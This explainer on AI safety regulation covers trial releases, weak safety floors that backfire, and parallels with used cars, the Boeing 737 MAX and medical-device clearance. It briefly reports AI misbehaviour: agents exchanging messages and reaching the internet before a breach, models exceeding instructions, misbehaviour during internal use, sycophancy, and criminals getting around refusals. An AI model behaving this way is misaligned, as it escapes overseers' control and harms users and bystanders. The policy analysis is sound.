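Late-night driving with a car full of friends has a high *a*, so restricting it is probably worthwhile even if the driver would have learned something. Daytime driving with a parent has a low *a*, and a rule that discouraged it could easily do more harm than good. A good programme therefore removes the driving that is most dangerous relative to what it teaches and leaves plenty of the rest.

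A strict AI release threshold could have the same drawback. It prevents harm from the models it stops, but it also prevents users, safety teams and regulators from learning how those models behave. When a later model passes, they may face a much more capable system and have less experience to draw on than they otherwise would. Nobody has measured *L* for an AI model, but it is possible to work out when learning from a small release would be worth the risk.

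### A model of testing, release and bans

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model this choice economically in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer chooses how much a new system differs from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but its side effects are more uncertain. Some side effects, such as being manipulated into bad decisions, fall on the user, while others, such as fraud or political polarisation, fall on everybody. The harm grows with the number of users, and the developer can learn about it by releasing the system to a small group before deciding whether to release it to all.

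Let *v* be what the system is worth to a user after subtracting the expected harm to that user. Let *s* be the expected harm that each additional user does to each person in the population through the side effects on others. With N households and one developer, society gains from an immediate general release if

v ≥ (N + 1)s

The developer can charge the user the whole of *v* but suffers only its own share of the harm, so it will release immediately if

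v ≥ s

With a million households and a system worth $100 to each user, the developer would release without a trial if *s* was at most $100. Society would want a trial once *s* passed about a hundredth of a cent. The two agree when the side effects are almost certainly tiny or could be enormous, and disagree in the wide range between. After the trial, the same comparison, made with the new estimate of harm, determines whether to release the system generally or withdraw it. If much uncertainty remains, withdrawal can be right even when the trial found little wrong.

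An example shows when a trial is worth more than a ban or an immediate release. Suppose 1,000 people could use a system for two equal periods. In each period, each user adds 10 units of benefit if the system is good and 20 units of harm if it is bad, counting its effects on everyone. One period of use by just 20 people is enough to reveal whether the system is good or bad.

| Chance that the system is good | Ban | Release to all, with withdrawal possible | Release to all, permanently | Trial with 20 users, then decide |
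| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −10,000 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 0 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 8,080 |

At 50%, each user adds an average of 5 units of harm per period. The trial causes only 100 units of expected harm and gives society an even chance of 10,000 units of benefit in the second period. At 80%, each user adds an average of 4 units of benefit, so withholding the system from 980 people for a whole period gives up a lot of benefit. Immediate release is then better if the developer can withdraw the system. If it can't, the trial is slightly better because it avoids a permanent release of a bad system.

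Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion about irreversible release in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the paper. They find that the best policy is to release the system without a trial if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and otherwise to ban it. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, so the information from a trial has no value. That makes sense if the trial itself is irreversible, for example if the first few users can copy the model's weights. But irreversibility makes a trial more valuable when a developer can end the trial but can't undo a general release, as with a hosted model whose weights the developer may later publish.

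The later version also allows for small trials that reveal nothing. The probability that a trial with *m* users produces information is

π(m) = (m/κ)ᵅ

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 1,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 10 users has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250 users has a 50% chance. Because the first few users contribute the most information, the model always recommends at least a small trial when uncertainty is too high for immediate release. The best size depends on how the likely future benefits compare with the harm that each extra user does now.

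Guerreiro and colleagues favour giving a regulator the power to require a trial and then to approve or refuse release. They argue that letting developers decide and making them pay for any damage can fail, because a developer who sincerely expects no harm doesn't expect to pay, and because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Even so, the earlier version finds that developers may build systems that are too novel. Some uncertainty remains after approval, and the developer bears only a small part of the resulting harm, so it has too little reason to choose a safer design. The regulator could threaten to ban anything beyond the ideal level of novelty, but it would be tempted to approve such a system once it exists and looks beneficial. A check on release is therefore a poor substitute for influence over what developers choose to build. The 2026 version can conclude that trials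 and approval achieve the best possible result because it takes the system's design as given.

Trials can also justify more ambitious systems. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a planner who has to release to everyone at once chooses a novelty level of 0.16, while a planner who can run a trial first chooses 10.7. At 10.7, there is a 90% chance that the system has harmful side effects. The planner accepts this risk because the example assumes that a tiny trial reveals any such effects completely, but real trials are far less reliable.

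### The case for gradual release

AI developers often argue that they can't learn enough about their models without letting people use them. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman accepts that AI poses serious risks, some hard to imagine in advance, and says that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." When the economists first presented their economic model, many people doubted that a company would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks to society. The economists now cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos as an example.

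Gradual release has benefits that the model leaves out. In the model, a trial reveals whether a system is harmful but doesn't improve it. Real developers can fix the faults that users find, as OpenAI did after its long-running AI model misbehaved during limited internal use. People outside the company can also adapt. A bank that has dealt with moderately convincing AI fraud should be better prepared for a more convincing kind.

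A driver carries experience from one stage to the next, but an AI developer replaces its model every few months. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to its successor. Experience also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the tests continued.

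A more basic objection is that a trial exposes people who never agreed to take part. In the model, people can avoid the risks to users by not buying the system, but they can't avoid harm from other people's use of it. In most drug trials, by contrast, the side effects fall on the volunteers. Learner drivers are a closer comparison, since they can hit pedestrians who had no say. Society accepts that risk partly because nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and partly because the law requires a supervisor in the car and makes someone pay for the damage. The model counts harm to bystanders, but it lets large benefits to other people outweigh that harm without the bystanders' consent. Anyone who thinks consent matters in its own right will want trials to be smaller, or better contained, than the model recommends.

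Trials of AI systems may also miss rare harms, as drug trials do. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, the second hundred users in a trial add about as much information as the first, so the model's reason for always running at least a small trial no longer holds. The developer may need thousands of users to learn anything, and a trial that large is nearly a general release. Some harms also take years to appear. In the model, short-run effects can therefore differ from long-run ones, so a successful trial leaves some uncertainty.

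Gradual release is therefore most convincing for faults that are common, quick to appear and fixable, such as an agent that regularly exceeds its instructions. It is much less convincing for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a single success could be catastrophic. Developers can learn more about that danger from controlled tests with harmless substitutes, where *a* is low and *L* may still be high.

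## When a rule for one company lets another do less

Risk can also move between companies, because a finished AI product is often the work of more than one. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes will usually start with a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, and adapt it. Both companies can make the product safer. The developer can train the model to behave well, test it and document its weaknesses. The software company can check it against real clinical work, have a person review its summaries and watch for errors. If a safety rule binds only the software company, the developer may leave more of the safety work to that company.

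Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out when this would make the product less safe than it would be with no rule, which they call backfiring. Their result is theoretical and describes what two self-interested companies would do under assumed costs and revenues. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. That headline is too broad, because the result concerns weak rules that fall mainly on the companies adapting a model, and some weak rules have no effect.

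### How the two companies decide

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. A general developer builds an AI model and brings its safety from 0 to β₀. A specialist then adapts it for one market and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the product earns rβ₁, where r is the revenue from each unit of safety. The developer gets a share δ of this revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Their profits are:

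developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Cost grows with the square of safety, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

A regulator first announces the rules. Each rule sets the minimum level of safety the technology must have when the company it applies to has finished with it. The developer then invests, and the specialist acts last. Either company can abandon the product if it expects to lose money, in which case neither earns anything.

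The way to solve the model is to work backwards from the specialist's decision. The specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Without a floor, it therefore adds

β₁ − β₀ = (1 − δ)r ÷ 2c₁

This amount is the same whatever the developer did, so the developer knows that each unit it adds will raise final safety by one unit. It invests until its own extra revenue, δr, equals its extra cost, 2c₀β₀, which gives

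β₀ = δr ÷ 2c₀

### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose r is 4, both cost constants are 1, and the companies always split the revenue equally. (In reality they might renegotiate the split after a new rule.) Each company then earns 2 for every unit of final safety. With no rules, the developer invests 1 and the specialist adds 1, so final safety is 2 and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

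Now the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 1.6 to meet the rule. The developer then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 and has no costs, which beats its old profit of 3. The specialist's profit drops to 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64, but that is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

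Before the rule, the developer could also have invested nothing, but the specialist would have stopped at 1 and the developer would have earned only 2. The floor guarantees that the specialist will do more of the work. The specialist now does 0.6 units more than before and the developer does 1 unit less, so the displacement ratio is about 1.7 if every unit of safety prevents the same amount of harm.

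A floor of 1.2 changes nothing, because a developer that invested nothing would earn only 2.4. A floor of 2.5 raises safety to 2.5, as the regulator intended. The specialist would lose money if it did all that work alone, so the developer must invest 2.5 − √5, or about 0.26, to keep the specialist in the market.

| Floor on the developer | Floor on the specialist | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
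| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.5 | None | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A regulator can reach a safety of 2.5 with a floor on either company, but the two rules differ greatly in who pays. With the floor on the specialist, the developer invests just enough to stop the specialist from leaving and keeps all the profit, so one unexpected bill could put the specialist out of business. If the specialist's floor were above 8, at least one company would lose money, and there would be no product.

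### When a floor backfires

A floor on the specialist backfires if it is below the safety level the companies would reach without it, and if the developer earns more by doing the minimum than by carrying on as before. The minimum is whatever keeps the specialist in the market. If that is zero, the developer gains by withdrawing when

β₁ − θ < δr ÷ 4c₀

where θ is the floor and β₁ is final safety without a rule. In the example the right-hand side is 0.5, so any floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires. At 1.6, the developer gives up 0.8 in revenue to save 1 in costs.

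Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some floor will backfire. The range of these floors widens as the developer's share grows. If the developer in the example received 10% of the revenue, only floors between 1.9 and 2 would backfire. If it received 90%, the range would run from about 1.17 to 2. A developer with a large share does most of the safety work when there is no rule, so it has more work to cut.

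In a fuller version, the companies also invest in performance, meaning how well the product does its job. Work on safety may make performance cheaper or more expensive to improve. Some floor still backfires if each company would invest in both when there is no rule, which Laufer and colleagues show will happen if

cₚₛ < √(cₚₚcₛₛ), cₚₛ < cₚₚrₛ ÷ rₚ and cₚₛ < cₛₛrₚ ÷ rₛ

Here p stands for performance and s for safety. The constants cₚₚ and cₛₛ are the costs of improving each alone, cₚₛ is the extra cost of improving both together, and rₚ and rₛ are the revenues from each. The conditions hold when safety and performance help each other, are independent, or interfere only mildly. If the market would support no safety, backfiring is impossible because safety can't fall below zero.

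The June 2025 text states this theorem for a floor just below the developer's own level of safety, which looks like a mistake. In the worked example, that floor would be just under 1, and the specialist would exceed it even if the developer did nothing. The earlier proof, which covers only safety, sets the floor just below the final level.

Letting the companies bargain over the split after they learn the rule does not remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues tried three kinds of bargain: one that maximises the companies' total profit, one that maximises the product of their profits, and one that maximises the smaller profit. They solved 49,686 versions of the game and found floors that backfired under all three.

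Bargaining can still keep a floor from lowering safety. In the worked example, companies that wanted the largest total profit would respond to a floor of 1.6 by cutting the developer's share to just under 40%. At that share the developer gains nothing by withdrawing, so safety stays at 2. But at a floor of 1.9, the companies make more in total by letting safety fall to 1.9.

Most general developers sell the same model to many specialists, so a rule for one product can make the others less safe. Suppose the developer in the example has two identical specialists. Without rules, it invests 2 because it earns money from both, and both products reach a safety of 3. If the regulator sets a floor of 2.6 for one product, the developer does best by cutting its investment to 1, which leaves the regulated product at 2.6 and the unregulated one at 2. With ten products and a floor of 10.6 on one of them,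 the other nine would fall from 11 to 10. A medical rule could therefore slightly weaken the model that law firms and banks use, and a regulator that looked only at medical products would miss this.

### Floors on both companies

In the worked example, the regulator can undo the damage from the floor of 1.6 by adding a floor of 1 for the developer, which restores final safety to 2. A floor of 0.45 would be enough, because a developer that did only that much would earn slightly less than 3 and so would go back to investing 1. But a floor of 0.4 would be too low, because the developer would earn 3.04 by doing the minimum. Laufer and colleagues accordingly find that rules can backfire when they bind both companies, but not when they bind only the developer.

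Higher safety floors for both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. With floors of 2 for the developer and 4 for the specialist, safety doubles from 2 to 4 and each company's profit rises from 3 to 4.

The companies could not reach this outcome by promising each other to do more. If the developer invested 2, the specialist would earn 4 by keeping its promise to add 2, but 5 by adding only 1. The developer would then make a profit of only 2, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not invest 2. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better individually by breaking the agreement. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation.

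A single company that did both jobs and kept all the revenue would also choose 2 and 4. The shortfall arises because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue. OpenAI both builds the models behind ChatGPT and sells the product, so under a rule for ChatGPT it would have no partner to leave the safety work to.

Laufer and colleagues prove that floors of this kind, set slightly above what the companies would do anyway, benefit both companies however they split the revenue. When performance is included, they prove this only for cases where safety and performance don't affect each other's costs too strongly. But in the example, floors of 3 and 6 would leave each company with the same profit as no rule, and higher floors would leave both worse off. A regulator might still want higher floors, because the model leaves out harm to people who are neither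 buyers nor sellers.

### Where the model may not fit

Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* why a specialist's safety work can only partly replace a developer's, although treating safety as one number makes them interchangeable. A general developer can't foresee every clinical use of its model, and a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses that it inherits from the model. If the specialist can't meet its safety floor without the developer's help, the developer has to contribute or lose the sale, so it has less room to cut its own safety work. But if the regulator's test misses the faults that the specialist can't find, the developer can neglect them and the product will still pass.

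The specialist in the model also never makes the technology less safe, although in reality further training can weaken an AI system's refusals. The finding that a floor on the developer alone never backfires depends on this assumption, because a safe AI system offers little protection if the specialist then makes it less safe.

The model assumes perfect enforcement, but doubts about enforcement can prevent a weak floor from backfiring. Suppose the developer invests nothing and the specialist ignores the floor of 1.6. The specialist stops at 1 and the developer earns 2. If the developer thinks the chance of this is more than one in six, it expects to earn less than 3 by withdrawing, so it keeps investing. Final safety is lowest, at only 1, when the developer trusts the regulator and the specialist gets away with ignoring the floor.

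Neither company is liable for harm to others. Suppose instead that a court made the developer pay damages that fell by 1 for each unit of final safety. With no floor, the developer would invest 1.5 and final safety would be 2.5. A floor of 1.6 would no longer backfire, but a floor of 1.9 would still lead the developer to invest nothing, reducing final safety to 1.9. Liability for the final result gives the developer a stronger reason to want a safe product, but the developer can still leave the safety investment to the specialist.

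*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing specialists. It assumes that only the specialists pay for safety failures, because the developer doesn't fully control how they train and use the model. Even without liability, the developer may invest in safety to increase its profits, because it bargains with each specialist over the access fee.

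Laufer and colleagues assume a single general developer and leave competition, among developers or among specialists, to later research. In the example, the developer's withdrawal cuts the specialist's profit from 3 to 0.64. If a rival offered a model with a safety of 1 on the same terms, the specialist would switch, provided it could tell which model was safer. That could stop the free-riding. But competition can also make developers less careful. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models firms racing to develop more powerful AI.

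Perhaps the most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. This is plausible for medical software, since a hospital will pay more for a product that makes fewer mistakes. The same hospital has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a criminal attack somebody else. If customers pay little for that kind of safety, companies would provide little of it without a rule, and almost any floor would be an improvement. A rule is therefore more likely to backfire when it covers ordinary product faults than when it covers the severe harms that AI developers' own release thresholds mostly address.

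### Rules that bind only the seller

If a general model has a fault, its developer can repair it once for everybody, so that a hundred specialist companies don't each have to find a way around it. This is a reason not to regulate only the company that puts an AI product on the market, even though that company knows how customers will use the product and is the last to handle it before they do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers use constraints across the wider AI ecosystem to govern general-purpose AI.

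A rule for the seller alone can make the product safer but leave risk elsewhere. In the example, a floor of 2.5 on the specialist raises the product's safety but cuts the developer's investment from 1 to 0.26. The specialist's filters and human reviewers don't cover the developer's own use of the AI model, so a stricter release check on the product could make internal deployment more dangerous if the developer responded as in the example.

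A floor can also become weak without anyone changing it. If r were 3 instead of 4, the companies in the example would reach a safety of 1.5 on their own, and a floor of 1.6 on the specialist would raise that slightly. If customers later became willing to pay more for safety and r rose to 4, safety would have reached 2 without the rule, but the same floor would hold it at 1.6. Regulators would have to keep reviewing the floor, and to do so they would need to know how safe the product would be without it, which is hard to observe.

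One remedy is to regulate the specialist's own work instead of the finished product. Suppose the specialist in the example had to add at least 1.6 units of safety, however safe the model was when it arrived. The specialist would add the same amount whatever the developer did, so the developer could no longer rely on it to make up for a less safe model. The developer would keep investing 1, and final safety would rise to 2.6. Such a rule might require a medical software company to run a set number of clinical tests. The drawback is that inspectors can count tests more easily than they can judge their quality.

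A specialist could also write the developer's duties into their contract, such as running certain tests before each new version of the model, which would work like a private floor on the developer. A large hospital chain may be able to demand such terms, but a small software company buying access from OpenAI probably can't. Laufer and colleagues consider only contracts that divide revenue in fixed proportions and acknowledge that other kinds might do better.

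The model does not show whether developers actually respond to rules in this way. Laufer writes that it is "not a measure of any existing law", and he and his colleagues use theory partly because they consider it prohibitive to test each kind of regulation empirically. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* suggests that developers may cut back on third-party safety audits when their customers have to meet a standard, but this is a prediction from the model, not a report of a developer doing so.

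To look for free-riding, a researcher could record how much safety testing developers did before and after a rule that bound only their customers, and compare developers that earn much of their revenue from the regulated use with those that earn little from it. A larger cut in testing by the first group would be evidence of free-riding. Comparing American states, as the seat-belt studies did, would not work well because developers sell the same model in all of them. Comparing medical tests with legal ones after a medical rule could also mislead, since a developer that cut its general safety work would weaken the model for both uses. The researcher would still have to test the finished products, because specialists may have made up for all the work the developers stopped doing.

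## Old products, modified designs and other jurisdictions as ways round a stricter check

In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, a company that faces a stricter safety rule can only change how much it invests or leave the market. Real companies and their customers can also keep using a product that predates the rule, present a new product as a small change to an old one, or move to a place where the rule doesn't apply.

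### Stricter standards for new cars keep old ones on the road

American fuel-economy standards apply only to new cars, but 94% of the cars on the road are more than a year old. A stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose used ones instead and used prices rise. Owners then repair some old cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Suppose an old car needs a $2,600 repair and would be worth only $2,500 afterwards. The owner will probably scrap it. If higher used prices raise the car's repaired value to $2,700, the repair is worth paying for. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982.

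Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated the size of the effect. They combined American registration records with used-car prices from 1999 to 2009 and counted a car as scrapped when it disappeared from the register, which included exported cars (about 5% of the total). About 1.6% of two-year-old cars disappeared each year, compared with more than 14% of 19-year-old cars.

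They wanted to know the scrap elasticity, which is the percentage change in the scrap rate when a car's value rises by 1%. Simply comparing prices with scrap rates would give the wrong answer. If mechanics' wages go up, for instance, owners scrap more cars, and the shortage raises the price of those that remain. Prices and scrapping then rise together, which hides some of the effect of price on scrapping.

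Jacobsen and van Benthem got round this by using changes in the price of gasoline. When gasoline becomes more expensive, a used Toyota Prius gains value relative to a Toyota Camry, for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of repairing either car. They first predicted each model's price from its fuel cost, then used the predicted price in

ln(scrap rate) = γ × ln(price) + fixed effects

where γ is the elasticity. The fixed effects allow for lasting differences between models of the same age, and for anything that affected all cars of a given age in a given year, such as a recession. The estimate of γ was about −0.7. In the data, 10.3% of 15-year-old cars disappeared each year, so a 10% rise in their value would cut that to about 9.6%.

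The researchers then used their estimates to simulate the American car market from 2009 to 2025. They compared a standard of 35 miles per gallon by 2020 with a stricter one that reached 41.7 in 2020 and 54.5 in 2025. If scrapping had not changed, the stricter standard would have saved 7,097 million gallons of gasoline. With the change in scrapping, it saved 6,212 million, a loss of 12.5%. The loss was 14% to 16% when they raised the standard by only one mile per gallon, and they give the overall range as 13% to 16%. An earlier version of the paper, by Jacobsen and van Benthem (2013), put the range at 13% to 23%.

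The displacement ratio is therefore around 0.15, so the standard still achieves most of its purpose. But the ratio rises as the standard gets stricter. The simulation also covered a tightening half as large as the main one and another half as large again, which makes it possible to work out how much each further step loses:

| Size of the tightening | Savings if scrapping did not change (million gallons) | Savings with the change in scrapping | Share lost overall | Share lost from the latest step |
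| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the main case | 3,882 | 3,517 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Main case | 7,097 | 6,212 | 12.5% | 16% |
| One and a half times the main case | 9,716 | 8,210 | 15.5% | 24% |

The last step loses almost a quarter of its savings, although the average loss is only 15.5%. A regulator deciding whether to tighten a standard again should look at the last column, because the average includes earlier steps, which lost a much smaller share. The loss grows because a stricter standard constrains more carmakers, which pushes more buyers towards used cars.

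The scrap elasticity comes from data on real cars and prices, but the lost fuel savings come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The loss falls to 6.6% if buyers are half as willing to switch between newer and older cars, and rises to 21.4% if gasoline costs $3.00 a gallon instead of $1.83.

The simulation also leaves out extra driving. A more efficient car is cheaper to run, so people drive it further, and American regulators assume that this cancels about 10% of the savings. Together, the two effects would cancel roughly a quarter of the savings. Gasoline use is the only harm the study measures, so it doesn't show whether people in older cars suffered worse injuries in crashes.

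### Customers who stay with an older AI model

AI companies often keep an old model available after they release a new one. If a stricter release threshold delays the new model, or makes it refuse more requests, some customers will stay with the old one, which may have weaker safeguards.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people use a developer's models. The old model does 2 units of harm per user and the new one does 1. After an ordinary release, 900 people switch to the new model, so total harm is 1,100 units. Under a stricter threshold, the new model does only 0.8 units per user, but it is more annoying to use, so only 800 people switch. If all 900 still switched, the threshold would prevent 0.2 units per person, or 180 in total. But 100 of them stay with the old model, which does 2 units of harm per user instead of 0.8, and this adds 120 units. The displacement ratio is 120/180,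 or 0.67, and total harm falls only from 1,100 to 1,040.

Customers do get attached to old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because many people complained. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them, so customers who went back to GPT-4o gave up some protection. They seem to have gone back mostly because they missed the old model's warmth. This is evidence that people will keep using a less safe model, but it doesn't show that a stricter release threshold caused them to.

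The comparison with cars also breaks down because an old car burns more fuel than a new one on the same journey, whereas an old AI model is usually less capable, which limits the harm it can do. A criminal who finds GPT-6 Astra's refusals too hard to get around could try its predecessor, but would get less help with a difficult attack. Old models are a bigger problem for harms that require little skill, such as writing fraudulent emails or encouraging a vulnerable user's delusions.

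Sometimes the old model is the safer one. While OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers continue to use GPT-6 Astra, which did better in two safety evaluations. The stricter check is beneficial here because it keeps customers on the older model.

A developer that tightens its release threshold could prevent most of this displacement of risk to older models by bringing those models up to the same standard or withdrawing them. An AI company can switch off an old model unless it has published the weights, whereas a government that wants old cars off the road has to persuade their owners, as the United States did when it paid people to trade in their "clunkers".

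Nobody seems to have measured how much displacement of this kind happens in AI. Developers could measure it fairly easily, since they know which model each customer uses. They could compare how quickly customers left the old model when the new one added strict safeguards and when it didn't, allowing for differences in price and quality.

### How the 737 MAX became an amendment

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that a design meets American safety rules. A maker that changes an approved design can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

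*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this route affected the design. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous version. In 2012 the FAA decided that these amounted to a significant change to the whole product, so the MAX had to meet current regulations. But Boeing could ask for an exception for parts of the plane that a change did not affect, or where meeting the current rule would add little to safety or be impractical.

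Boeing used an exception to avoid installing a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems had been common on new airliners since 1982. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that complying with the rule would threaten the programme's budget and schedule and significantly affect pilot training. It proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and suggested asking the finance staff "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think the system could have reduced confusion in the cockpit during both crashes.

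Pilot training mattered even more to Boeing. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the two versions interchangeably. Boeing's chief engineer on the programme told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". According to the committee, this objective limited what engineers could add. For example, Boeing left out a backup calculation of airspeed, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

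The objective also influenced how Boeing described MCAS, the software at the centre of both crashes. Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS automatically pushed it back down. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep the name inside the company but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed to the plan.

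Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its staff repeatedly told the FAA about the software by name and called it new. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew of MCAS, but that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, which made its importance hard to see. The panel thought that with fuller information, the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely and would then probably have found that it could overpower the pilots' controls.

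MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the plane's nose against the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, until the plane crashed into the sea. A faulty reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 five months later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA-approved training for experienced 737 pilots took about two hours on a computer.

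### Would a new certificate have made the plane safer?

A committee set up by the US Department of Transportation asked a range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new certificate. They all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because amending the existing certificate had let Boeing avoid safety rules written since 1967.

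The engineer is probably right about the alerting system, since an entirely new design would have had to include one. The experts may also be right that a new certificate would not have prevented the mistakes with MCAS. Boeing could have connected the software to a single sensor and overestimated pilots' reactions in a new plane too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that certification did not routinely require good methods for testing how pilots respond to failures, and it did not limit this criticism to amended certificates.

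Boeing also had strong reasons to modify the 737 that were unrelated to certification. Airbus had launched a more efficient rival, and American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. An industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the old one about $3 billion. Stricter rules for new designs presumably accounted for some of that difference, but the House committee doesn't say how much.

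The documents therefore show that the lighter route influenced the design of the MAX, which is more direct evidence than exists for most kinds of displacement. They don't show how many deaths the stricter route caused by encouraging Boeing to avoid it. Measuring that would require comparing modified planes before and after the FAA tightened its rules for new ones, and fatal airliner crashes are too rare for the comparison to reveal much.

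The simulator rule is a better example of a threshold that backfired in a particular case. If a new version differed enough from the old one, airlines would have to pay for simulator sessions, so Boeing had an incentive to make the differences small or make them look small. Leaving out a safety feature kept the differences small, and playing down MCAS made them look smaller. Requiring some simulator training for every new version would have cost airlines more but removed the incentive. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

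Congress responded to the crashes by changing the certification process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) describes a bill that addressed the staff report's recommendations, and a version of the reforms became law that December. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The law also barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system.

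Boeing had not finished certifying two other versions of the MAX by that date, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. A reasonable argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between versions with different alerts might make mistakes. But that argument applies to every later version of the 737, so the design could remain exempt for as long as Boeing keeps modifying it.

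### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The United States has a similar route for medical devices, and companies use it far more often. The riskiest new devices need full approval from the FDA, usually with clinical trials. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a moderate-risk device usually only has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Most of these applications include no clinical trial.

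The older device may have reached the market because it resembled an even older one. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010, after many patients needed a second operation to replace it. They found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. Each step may have looked small, but nobody had tested the final combination in a clinical trial before surgeons began implanting it. The international panel found a similar weakness in the certification of the 737 MAX. The FAA's process handled single changes well but did not adequately assess their cumulative effects.

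The best-known recall figures come from Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), who studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through full approval. Thousands of devices a year go through 510(k) and only a few dozen new ones get full approval, so these shares are a poor measure of an individual device's risk. A fair comparison would also have to account for the greater inherent danger of devices that need full approval.

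Kadakia and colleagues (2023) made a more useful comparison, among devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Devices based on an older device with a serious recall were more than six times as likely as others to have a serious recall themselves. Some of the difference is probably because certain kinds of device, such as ventilators, are hazardous whichever older model the maker chooses. The finding is still a good reason not to accept a recalled device as evidence that a new one is safe.

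In 2011, an Institute of Medicine panel recommended that the FDA replace the 510(k) process, because two devices can be equivalent without either being safe. Manufacturers and many doctors replied that the process gets useful improvements to patients quickly, and the FDA kept it. Requiring full trials for every improved catheter would also do harm, because patients would have to use the older one for longer.

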